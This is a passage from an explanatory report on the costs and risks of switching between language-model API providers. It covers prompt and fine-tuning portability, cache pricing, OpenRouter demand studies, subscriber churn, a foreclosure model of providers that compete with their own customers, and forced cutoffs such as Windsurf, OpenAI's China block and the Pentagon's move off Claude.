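Casey and colleagues used the hand-marked answers to correct the scores and give each comparison an uncertainty range. They took those answers from many models, because a grader that works well on one model's mistakes may miss another's. A team can reuse such a sample when it later switches models, but it has to check the grader again if it changes the grading model.

### Fine-tuning

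Fine-tuning trains a model further on a customer's own examples. It changes that model's parameters, so the result cannot be moved to another model. After a switch, the customer's software still runs, but the new model is worse at whatever the old one learned from fine-tuning. The customer has to train again and compare the results.

PayPal's commerce agent, which helps shoppers find and buy products, spent more than half of its response time searching for products, according to *NEMO-4-PAYPAL* (Garg, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Engineers from PayPal and NVIDIA therefore generated 10,000 examples from customer chat records and trained 20 versions of a small open-weight NVIDIA model. The best version cut the agent's response time by 49% and monthly computing costs by 45%. It scored 2.49 out of 5 for quality on a difficult test, compared with 2.03 for the same model without the training.

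Ren Zhang, who leads AI products at PayPal, told VentureBeat that fine-tuning a smaller model for this agent improved accuracy, but not enough. Marshall reports that PayPal later decided to fine-tune less. Fine-tuning takes a specialist team, Zhang said, and with each new release "you have to now fine-tune again with the new model".

PayPal still has its 10,000 examples, so a second round of training should cost less than the first. It also trained an open-weight model, which it can run on any host for as long as it likes. A customer that fine-tunes a proprietary model usually cannot download the result, so if it leaves the provider, it loses both the model and the work that went into training it.

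### Embeddings and stored data

A program that searches documents often stores an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It computes an embedding of each question and looks for the passages with the closest numbers. Each embedding model assigns numbers differently, so a firm cannot use one model for the questions and another for the documents. If the lists differ in length, the database rejects the search. If the lengths match, the program returns irrelevant passages without an error, and the team may blame the model that writes the answers.

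A firm that changes its embedding model must compute every embedding again. A million passages of 500 tokens each come to 500 million tokens, which would cost $50 at ten cents per million. Rebuilding the database and deciding again how close a match must be will probably cost more. A firm can avoid this by keeping its old embedding model and changing only the model that writes the answers.

Conversations and files stored on a provider's servers cause a more obvious failure. The program refers to them by identifiers that another provider cannot recognize, so its requests fail at once. The firm has to retrieve the text and send it to the new provider, which is simple if it kept its own copy. Some data may be impossible to move, because providers often return a model's reasoning only in encrypted form, and a provider's memory feature may hold notes about users that the firm never saw.

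### What the prompt cache is worth

A prompt cache is also stored on the provider's servers, and a customer who switches cannot take it along. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured the effect of losing it. They sent the same long conversation to DeepSeek's flash model, which had already processed and cached it, and to Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash, which had not. They ran 20 rounds at each of three conversation lengths (10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens) and put a unique marker in every sentence so that Alibaba's servers could not reuse text from earlier rounds.

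Moving a conversation from DeepSeek to Alibaba cost 1,225% more than staying when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, 2,412% more at 100,000 tokens and 2,529% more at 200,000. But when DeepSeek also had to process the conversation from scratch, Alibaba charged 44% to 47% less.

The providers' prices explain both results. The table shows the charge for the conversation alone at 100,000 tokens, using DeepSeek's peak prices. Alibaba's model divides the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens.

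| Model and state of the cache | Tokens | Yuan per million tokens | Charge in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, cached | 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek, not cached | 100,000 | 2.00 | 0.200 |
| Alibaba, not cached | 138,000 | 0.80 | 0.110 |
| Alibaba, cached | 138,000 | 0.10 | 0.014 |

Moving raises the charge from 0.004 yuan to 0.110, nearly 28 times as much. The measured increase was a little smaller because every request also contains a new question and an answer, which cost the full price at either provider. Those charges make up a smaller share of the total as the conversation gets longer, so the percentage increase rises with length.

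The increase comes from losing DeepSeek's cache discount, which takes 98% off the price of text it has already processed. It is not a penalty for leaving, since Alibaba charges newcomers nothing extra. A customer who stays with DeepSeek but lets the cache expire also loses the discount and pays 0.200 yuan, almost twice what moving would cost.

The amounts are also tiny. Once Alibaba has cached the old text, each further request costs 0.014 yuan for it, so the one-time cost of moving a conversation is about 0.097 yuan, or 1.4 US cents. A firm that moved 10,000 open conversations of this length at once would pay about $136. It could avoid even that by starting new conversations with Alibaba and letting the old ones finish with DeepSeek. But if it uses a gateway that switches providers mid-conversation, it may pay the full price repeatedly.

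After the move, Alibaba's cached price for the old text is still more than three times DeepSeek's. A new customer would face the same lasting difference, so it is not a switching cost. Much of the difference in delay also lasts. At 200,000 tokens, DeepSeek began to answer after 1.5 seconds with its cache, while Alibaba took 70.6 seconds without a cache and 41.4 seconds with one.

The percentages depend heavily on this pair of models. Anthropic's usual discount on cached text is smaller than DeepSeek's, so the first request after moving from Claude to a rival with the same normal price would cost 900% more than staying. Lu and colleagues propose a discount on old text that customers could take between providers, but no provider offers one.

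### Portable parts, and repairs that staying also requires

People who think switching is easy reply that a careful team can keep most of these layers portable. Box advises companies to assume that the model, the harness and the embeddings will all change, and to separate the stable parts of a system from the code behind them. When Box rebuilt its agents, it extended its format for defining them instead of replacing it. It also counts its tests among its most valuable assets. Firms can similarly separate a prompt's task description from the lines that correct one model's mistakes, and keep their own copies of conversations, documents and training examples.

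To stay portable, a firm needs someone to maintain the separation and may give up some performance, a loss that brings no benefit if it never switches. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that a prompt written to suit every model would usually do worse than one tuned for the model in use.

Defenders also point out that a provider's own upgrades require much of the same repair. Wang and colleagues' main example, the move from GPT-4o to o3, is between two OpenAI models. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio describes rewriting prompts for a new version of a model, which took a couple of months the first time. An upgrade can also make results worse. *SR-Fraud* (2026) found that newer Opus, Sonnet and GPT models did worse than earlier ones at detecting payment fraud.

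Verint's experience supports this reply most directly. Its provider was retiring Claude 3 Haiku, so the team had to test a replacement whether or not it stayed with Anthropic. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most accurate answers, but it cost more and was unavailable in some of the regions Verint serves. The team chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite for jobs that involve files. Casey and colleagues tried to adapt the old Claude prompt to Nova by hand and with two kinds of software, but none of the new versions was clearly better than the original, which carried over "surprisingly well". Answering questions from supplied documents is a fairly simple task for a model, so a firm with a complicated agent should expect more trouble.

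This overlap can matter a lot to a small customer. If an upgrade would require $36,000 of the $48,000 of repairs anyway, switching adds only $12,000. The firm that spends $5,000 a month recovers that in eight months, instead of the 32 it would need to recover the full $48,000. It gets this benefit only if it moves when an upgrade is due. If it moves a year earlier, it pays the whole $48,000 at a time when staying would require no repairs.

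Some of the work of changing providers isn't needed when a firm upgrades to a newer model from the same provider. The firm still has to fine-tune again and loses its prompt cache, but it keeps its stored conversations and files, its message format, and any harness that works only with that provider's models.

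## The view that customers stay by preference

A firm that keeps upgrading from one Claude model to the next may do so because it thinks Claude does the job better than any competing model. Supporters of this view say that loyalty alone is not evidence of lock-in, because models differ in ways that buyers care about.

According to *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), competition will push prices down to the cost of running the models if they are interchangeable, but providers can charge more and still keep their customers if they are not. Economists call a difference vertical when all buyers agree which product is better, and horizontal when buyers would choose different products at the same price. Horizontal differences matter a lot in this market because better models come out many times a year and no provider can always have the best one. A provider whose models suit a particular group of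 customers can keep that group even if it falls behind on general ability. The essay *Up the Stack* takes the opposite position, that models are largely undifferentiated and switching costs are low.

OpenRouter is a good test of this view because a customer there can move from Claude to Gemini by changing the model name. The customer still has to adapt and test its prompts and harness, but if it stays with one provider, differences in message format cannot be the reason.

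### Where a new model's users come from

Fradkin collected daily token counts for 249 models from OpenRouter's public pages between January 11 and April 11, 2025, and tracked how the counts changed around three model releases.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24. Its use rose quickly while use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, and there was no obvious change in the use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek's models or Llama. Demirer and colleagues later reexamined this release and found that the older Claude model lost nearly as many tokens as the newer one gained.

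Fradkin suggests that the people willing to pay for the best coding model were already using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found it easy to upgrade, or that some users were attached to the brand. Prompts tuned for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have needed fewer changes to work on its successor than on a rival's model. All of these explanations would produce the same pattern in the token counts.

By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model released on February 5, soon overtook every model Fradkin compared it with, yet none of them lost use. Fradkin interprets this as a sign that it mostly attracted new work. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly from late March without visible losses elsewhere. Its first version was free and capped the number of requests per customer, so its early growth is weak evidence of what buyers would pay for.

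Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Gemini scored 72.9% on Aider's coding test, and Claude scored 60.4% without extended reasoning. Claude was still used more. Fradkin thinks benchmarks may miss something that programmers value, but also mentions branding and the fact that some coding tools fit one model better than others. Users see a good fit between tool and model as quality, and they would also have to replace it if they switched models.

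Demirer and colleagues studied more releases:

- Claude Sonnet 4 took most of its early use from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many customers kept using the older model. The two came from the same provider at nearly the same price. Demirer and colleagues see this as a sign that the models differ in ways benchmarks miss, but customers who did not want to retune their prompts would have stayed as well.
- xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 took a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week of its release in August 2025, helped by being free in the coding tool Roo Code. Use of Claude Sonnet 4 continued on its earlier path.
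- On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share of firms using the two most popular models fell steeply as soon as GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so this too was mostly an upgrade within one provider.

These are totals for each model and do not track individual customers. Flat usage of GPT-4o could mean that nobody left, or that some customers left while others arrived. OpenRouter's daily volume also grew about fivefold during the three months Fradkin studied, so a rival whose usage held steady was losing share, perhaps because new customers were choosing Claude or Gemini instead.

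### Turnover, and what buyers pay for

Demirer and colleagues found that the leading models on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025, which should not happen if switching costs were trapping most of its customers. The ten most-used models of December handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens that month, up from about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first among providers at some point in the year.

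The pattern varied with the kind of work. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 right after each release, until Grok Code Fast 1 took the lead. People using models for trivia or marketing were slower to adopt new versions. No model led in every kind of work, and buyers in different fields chose models of very different ability. Demirer and colleagues measured ability with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks. The models used for programming averaged 0.51 on this index, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimization and $0.17 for translation.

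Most buyers did not want the strongest model. The best one scored above 0.7 in December 2025, but 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. As models improved during 2025, the median score of the tokens buyers bought rose from 0.30 to 0.44, while the average price per token stayed about the same. A 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, which uses only the OpenRouter data, also finds that no single model dominates. This fits the view that customers choose models with the ability a job needs at a price that suits them.

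The price of open-weight models is harder to explain in this way. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models after allowing for benchmark score, length limits, age and provider, and found open-weight models about 87% cheaper than proprietary ones (rounded to 90% in the abstracts of both versions). Their introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30%, but in their weekly figures it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, when xAI's proprietary models had become popular. Either way, most tokens went to models that cost several times more than open-weight models with the same scores.

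### Paying six times more

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares proprietary and open-weight models using OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Proprietary models accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue, and cost about six times as much as open-weight models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the open-weight models that people used averaged 89.6% of the proprietary models' score. In the first half of 2025, the best open-weight model took an average of 13 weeks to match the best proprietary model, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

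Nagle and Yue also found popular proprietary models that scored lower than a cheaper open-weight model, so buyers' reasonable willingness to pay more for the last tenth of the score does not fully explain their choices. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA by 0.75 to 0.67 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 0.52 to 0.46. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Across all the models, open-weight ones were used 63% to 88% less than proprietary ones with similar prices and scores, although the gap was not statistically significant in every version of the calculation.

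To estimate what this costs buyers, Nagle and Yue calculated the effect of moving all use of each such proprietary model to an open-weight model that scored higher and cost less. The average price would fall by 70.7%, and the average score would rise by 14.3%. They estimated the possible saving across the whole API market at $24.8 billion a year, a rough figure because OpenRouter handled only around 1% of that market. Some of the saving would not require an open-weight model, since some customers could have moved to a newer, cheaper proprietary one.

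Paying six times as much for a proprietary model can be sensible. Suppose it costs a shop 6 cents per customer question and answers 95% correctly, while an open-weight model costs 1 cent and answers 94% correctly. Over 10,000 questions, the open-weight model saves $500 but gives 100 more wrong answers. If each wrong answer costs the shop more than $5 in staff time or refunds, the proprietary model is the better buy. When the open-weight model has the higher benchmark score, this argument holds only if the benchmark ranks the two models wrongly for the shop's task. That could easily happen, because a test of graduate-level science is a poor measure of how well a model follows a refund policy.

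Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations and say that their data cannot separate them. The list includes switching costs, security worries, the wish for an established company to hold responsible if something goes wrong, and ignorance of cheaper models. They also met organizations that believed a foreign open-weight model could send their data abroad even if they ran it on their own machines.

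### How buyers respond to prices

Price elasticity measures how much buyers cut back when a price rises. An elasticity of −1 means that a 10% price increase reduces use by about 10%. Locked-in customers should respond weakly to price, so an elasticity near zero might seem to show lock-in.

Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of −1.11 by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day, because proprietary models rarely change price. A host that raises its price by 10% loses about 11% of its tokens, mostly because customers move to other hosts or use less. The estimate does not describe customers leaving one model developer for another.

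The switching cost is close to zero here, because every host offers the same model and OpenRouter handles the move. Even so, many customers stayed with a host that raised its price, at least in the short run. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and many customers probably never compare them. A weak response to price is therefore poor evidence of lock-in. The customers' own response may be even weaker than the measured one, because OpenRouter's routing software favors cheap hosts and caused some of the movement.

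In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a New York University paper, Lisk (2026) estimated movement between competing models. Lisk used 27 weeks of data, from August 2025 to February 2026, and combined 53 models into 20 products, such as one provider's flagship models or its cheap ones. Lisk then divided the products into two groups, open-weight and proprietary, and fitted a standard demand model in which products can compete more closely within a group than between groups.

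If one product's price rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%. The ratio of the first increase to the second is 14.9, with a 95% interval from 10 to 49. These estimates depend on an assumption about how much model use happens outside OpenRouter. Values smaller than Lisk's main one barely changed the ratio, but a somewhat larger value pushed it above 50, and an even larger one gave an impossible result.

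Some of the better evidence for preference is that customers move among proprietary models but seldom to open-weight ones. Switching costs do not easily explain this pattern, because they would hold a customer to one provider. On OpenRouter, moving from Claude to DeepSeek takes no more coding than moving from Claude to Gemini, and either move means adapting the prompts. A shared preference for the most capable models or for familiar vendors explains the pattern better.

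That argument has two weaknesses. Lisk chose the two groups in advance and did not test whether customers are also divided by provider. The calculation also treats a move from Google's flagship to Google's cheap models like a move from Google to Anthropic, so some of the movement within the proprietary group may not have involved a change of provider.

Lisk also found that when a product's own price rises by 10%, its use falls by only about 8%. A provider in that position could raise its price and earn more while running fewer requests. Lisk suggests that providers are instead holding prices down to win customers who will later find it costly to leave. The estimate is shaky, since changing the assumption about outside use moved the elasticity from −0.78 to −1.10.

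### The move to cheap models in 2026

The 2025 figures are out of date. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the service processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of December 1, 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Agents sent 79% of November's tokens, up from 19% a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22.

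The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). OpenRouter attributes 28% of that fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to greater reuse of cached text. So the reluctance that Nagle and Yue found had limits. Agents resend the same material many times, which makes token prices matter much more, and buyers responded by choosing cheaper options.

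The platform's weekly volume grew 46-fold, so about 98% of the tokens in late November 2026 were additional to those of a year before. The totals therefore mainly reflect what people choose for new programs, and they do not establish that old customers moved. Firms could have left their original programs on Claude and built new agents on DeepSeek, and the totals would look the same as if many firms had switched. The totals are still useful because a new program has no switching cost.

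### How large firms differ

OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mostly app developers, disproportionately young and startup-oriented. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent use in 2025 and role-play for about 15%. Large firms more often buy directly from a provider or through a cloud company, with negotiated prices and a security review of each supplier.

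People who choose a gateway probably like trying new models, so turnover on OpenRouter probably overstates how readily a bank or an insurer would switch. Nagle and Yue use the same reasoning to argue that open-weight models are even more underused outside OpenRouter. A large firm has more code and more approvals to redo, but because its bill is larger, it also recovers the cost of that work sooner. Demirer and colleagues checked some of their findings against Azure, which has more established customers. The Azure records run only to June 2025 and cover mainly OpenAI's models, so they cannot show how often large firms leave OpenAI for a rival.

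### Telling preference from switching cost

A customer may stay with a provider for years for any of four reasons, and the sales figures look much the same in each case. The model may be better at the customer's job in a way that benchmarks miss. The customer may stay out of habit, without having reconsidered the choice. It may not know that a better offer exists, or it may know but be locked in by the cost of switching. Customers should react differently to a disruption in their routine depending on which reason applies.

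| Why the customer stays | A new customer with the same needs | After an outage forces a month on a rival | After a fair trial on its own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better quality that benchmarks miss | Picks the same model | Goes back | Stays |
| Habit | Often picks a rival | Often remains with the rival | May move, now that it has thought about it |
| Poor information | Picks the same model if equally uninformed | Remains if the rival proves good | Moves |
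| Switching cost | Picks a rival | Remains, since it has done much of the work | Prefers the rival but stays until the gain covers the cost |

Such tests require records that follow each customer over time, with the date it started, the models it used and the prices it paid. OpenRouter's public pages give totals for each model and lists of its largest users. OpenRouter and the providers hold the detailed records.

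Some natural events would help show whether customers stay by preference or because switching is hard. When a provider retires a model, even customers who stay have to do some work, so if many more leave then than at other times, switching costs were probably holding some of them. Temporary discounts are also useful. Many programmers tried Grok Code Fast 1 while it was free in Roo Code, and those who kept using it once they had to pay either liked it or had got used to it. A blind trial, which hides the models' names, could distinguish these two explanations.

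Demirer and colleagues say that the ideal experiment would give randomly chosen customers access to a new model and withhold it from others. That would show which existing models the new one replaces. To learn why the remaining customers stay, an experimenter could offer some of them free engineering help with the move. If many then left, the cost of the engineering work was the obstacle.

### Subscribers with no code to change

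Monthly subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude have no program to rewrite if they switch, so their behavior shows what buyers do when most of the switching cost is absent. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers up to April 2026. About 2.9% of them paid for a major AI service. After a year, 20% to 45% of subscribers were still paying, depending on the provider. OpenAI kept the most, about 45%, while Netflix and Spotify keep nearly 70%, according to IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026).

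IT之家 reports that in a month when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the rate at which subscribers switched to it from other providers or renewed rose by about 25%. Some subscribers who leave stop paying for AI altogether, so low retention overstates how often people switch providers.

Egan and colleagues followed the same people over time, so they could separate a general liking for AI from a liking for one provider, which the OpenRouter totals do not allow. They found only small preferences for particular providers. People who valued OpenAI's service tended to value Anthropic's as well, and they increasingly treated the services as substitutes. IT之家 gives the estimated price elasticity as −4.6, so a provider that raised its price by 10% would lose 46% of its subscribers.

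That is a far stronger response than the 8% to 11% in the two OpenRouter studies. Switching costs would produce a difference in this direction, but the figures are not directly comparable, because one counts subscribers to a monthly plan and the others count tokens. Businesses may also have better reasons to care which model they use, because models differ more on long jobs than on short ones.

The consumer results weaken the claim that people simply grow fond of one provider's models, but they don't rule out the claim that demanding work reveals real differences between models. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) suggests that integration and pricing may decide which providers keep their subscribers. A subscriber who has connected an assistant to their email and calendar would have to rebuild those connections after switching, much as firms already have to rebuild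 their integrations.

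## The view that the risk is the provider's power to cut off or change access

The calculations so far assume that the customer decides when to move. Others see the main danger in cases where someone else decides. The provider may stop selling to a customer, change the terms, or have to obey a government that orders it to stop. The customer then pays the ordinary switching cost and also loses whatever its program did until a replacement works. If moving takes longer than the notice period,

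days without service = days needed to move − days of notice

Suppose the shop's two engineers need 42 days to switch providers. The shop loses no service if it gets 60 days' notice of a cutoff, but with 15 days' notice, which is what OpenAI gave developers in China in 2024, it goes 27 days without its customer-service program. A customer that prefers its present provider to every rival runs the same risk, so it can be badly exposed to a cutoff without being locked in.

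### When the supplier is also a rival

People who hold this view worry most about providers that compete with their own customers, and coding tools are the clearest case. Anthropic sells Claude to companies that make coding tools and also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) lists GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf and Replit as tools that use Claude while competing with Claude Code, and puts Claude Code's share of AI programming tools at 54%.

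Besanson uses game theory to work out when a provider gains by treating such customers badly. Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses its control over something its rivals need to push them out of a market. In the first stage of the game, the provider sets the price of API access and the quality of service for its own application and each rival's. Rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. In the second stage, each company decides how much effort to put into its application and what to charge, and consumers choose among the applications.

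A provider can weaken a rival that uses its API without cutting off access, by answering the rival's requests more slowly, accepting fewer of them, allowing shorter inputs or holding back features. The rival would struggle to prove that this was deliberate, because overloaded servers cause the same symptoms. Poor service makes the rival's application worse, and because the rival then has fewer customers, it has less reason to invest in the parts it builds itself.

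A provider can also offer its strongest model only to selected partners. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was far ahead on cybersecurity tests, to about twelve partners. Besanson accepts that safety can justify such limits and notes that the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic.

### When worse service pays

In Besanson's game, the provider gives its own application better service than its rivals' when

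α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the provider's gain in its own application from a wider gap in service. There, α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the language model, m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's market share. The right side is the API revenue the provider gives up because some rivals leave or stay out. There, p is the price of API access, ρ is the chance that a rival enters, η measures how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality the rival gets.

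Much of the left side may come from improving the provider's own application, which accounts for the term (1 − S). Only s comes from making a rival's application worse. If the provider has 30% of the market and each rival has 5%, (1 − S) is 0.70 of the 0.75 in the brackets. A gap in service is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and the provider has a strong incentive to degrade a rival's service only if that rival has many customers to lose.

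The game also has each rival pay a flat fee for access. Real providers charge by token, so they lose API revenue whenever a rival loses a customer. Suppose a provider earns $10 a month from each subscriber to its own coding tool and $4 a month from the API use of each subscriber to a rival tool. The provider slows the rival's requests, and 1,000 subscribers leave the rival, 600 of them for the provider's tool. The provider gains $6,000 a month in subscriptions and loses $4,000 a month in API revenue.

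That $2,000 profit disappears if the rival can easily switch providers. If the rival sends the requests of just 500 of its remaining 9,000 subscribers to another provider, the first provider loses another $2,000 and gains nothing overall by slowing the service. In Besanson's formula, easy substitution means a high η, which raises the right side until worsening the service is no longer profitable. Besanson says gateways and similar software weaken the incentive for this reason.

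In the game's second version, which adds a switching cost, rivals build on the provider's API in the first period, when it treats them well. In the second period, the provider lowers the quality of service until each rival is indifferent between staying and leaving. If a rival could earn $500,000 with another provider and moving costs $48,000, the provider can reduce the rival's earnings to $452,000. If moving costs $800, it can reduce them only to $499,200. Rivals that expect this treatment may never enter the market.

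### One provider or several

Besanson's game has only one provider, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell leading models to businesses. Besanson argues that a customer that has fitted its software to one provider's models may depend on that provider even in a market with several. But this assumes much of the lock-in that the result depends on. The assumption is reasonable for a coding tool whose harness works well only with Claude, but not for a program that already sends requests to two providers.

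Competition among providers helps makers of coding tools less than it helps other customers, because the alternative providers also sell competing tools. A toolmaker that leaves Anthropic for OpenAI is then buying from a company that sells its own coding tool, Codex. Each provider still wants the toolmaker's API revenue, which limits how badly any of them can treat it, unless they all give outside toolmakers worse service. Besanson leaves that last possibility to later work.

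Besanson also applies the game to real companies and ranks Google first for its incentive to discriminate, with a quality gap of about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula can't produce that gap from Besanson's figures for Google (α = 0.80, m = 0.40 and 20 rivals). With the remaining cost term set to 1, as Besanson does, the gap equals the left side of the formula minus the right, and the left side can't exceed about 0.084 whatever the market shares are. The ranking depends on these figures, but the trade-off between winning customers and losing API revenue doesn't.

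There is also little evidence that providers have behaved this way. In April 2026, Besanson found no public sign that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than competing products. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse, but Anthropic denied deliberately moving computing power away from it, and Besanson notes that a capacity shortage would look the same. Besanson proposes testing for favoritism by sending identical requests through a provider's own product and its API at the same time of day for several months.

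### Windsurf loses Claude

In the best-known dispute between a provider and a coding tool, Anthropic openly cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early June 2025, shortly after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic gave less than a week's notice, according to Windsurf's statement, now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

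Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other hosts but could not get enough in time. It stopped offering the Claude 3 models directly to free users, who could still use them with their own Anthropic keys, and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. It said it had been willing to pay Anthropic for the capacity.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited limited computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025). Windsurf was still independent (Techzine, 2025), so Anthropic acted before OpenAI's takeover, which never happened. On July 14, Cognition, another maker of coding tools, agreed to buy Windsurf instead. On July 16, about six weeks after the cut, Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Free users still had to supply their own API keys.

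Windsurf did not publish how many users it lost. It already offered other companies' models, so its service never stopped, but it could not quickly replace the model that many of its users wanted. Besanson's game doesn't fit the case well, since Anthropic's stated concern was who would own Windsurf. The case does show that a toolmaker can lose a supplier because of news about its own sale.

### Customers barred by country or owner

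OpenAI has never officially sold API access in mainland China, but many developers there used it anyway. On June 24, 2024, OpenAI emailed users that it would block API traffic from unsupported places starting July 9, according to *US’ OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (Shi, 2024). The block also covered Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Chinese providers competed for the departing customers within a day or two. Zhipu offered 50 million free tokens for its GLM-4 model, and Alibaba offered 22 million for one of its Qwen models, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. The shop's twenty-message conversation used about 100,000 tokens, so 50 million would cover about 500 like it. Baidu's offer was worth more to heavy users, because it added free tokens to match their OpenAI usage.

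TechNode (2024) reports that Baidu advertised a zero-cost move but charged for further training, prompt tuning and custom development. Repointing was free, but the work Baidu charged for is the more expensive part of the change.

Many customers may not have needed to move. Developers who used overseas servers reported no immediate effect, according to Caixin Global (2024). Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, continued to serve customers in Hong Kong and directed others in China to its local partner. OpenAI's block applied only to its own API, so these customers could still use its models through a second host.

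Anthropic went further in 2025 by restricting access based on ownership. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places such as China, wherever it operates. A Singapore software firm with a 60% Chinese parent would lose access to Claude, although Singapore is a supported country. The Decoder reported that the rule took effect immediately. Anthropic announced no transition period and did not say how many firms the rule affected. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic expected to lose some revenue.

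### The Pentagon gives up Claude

The largest forced departure began with a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once and gave the Pentagon six months to do so, according to PBS. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department's contractors from using its products as well.

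Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude there, said that replacing the model was simple. The harder work was in the software around it. Palantir's Maven system supplies intelligence analysis and helps choose targets. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times (2026), that Maven used prompts and workflows engineers had built with Claude Code, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system.

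Each replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that approval could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an old one. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching large data sets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others delayed the work because they expected the two sides to settle, and contractors had to decide whether to commit to another provider or stay ready to return quickly to Claude.

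The move took much less time than Saunders feared. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Air Force Research Laboratory had given its contractors a deadline of September 1 (TechNews, 2026, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, seven months after the designation and about five weeks after its target date (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴出*, citing the BBC). A private company might not move as fast, because the Pentagon controls its own approval process.

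No one has published the cost of switching. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to play down the loss of Claude. In March, contractors had told Reuters that Claude was the best model available and that Grok gave inconsistent answers. Michael did concede that the Pentagon had made a mistake, unrelated to the dispute, in being "solely reliant on one model".

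### The court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts heard the case. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one designation, ruling that it was unlawful punishment. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could still stop using Claude but could not forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

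On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The government's reasoning, that a customer should fear whoever controls the model, would apply to any proprietary model. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

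Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

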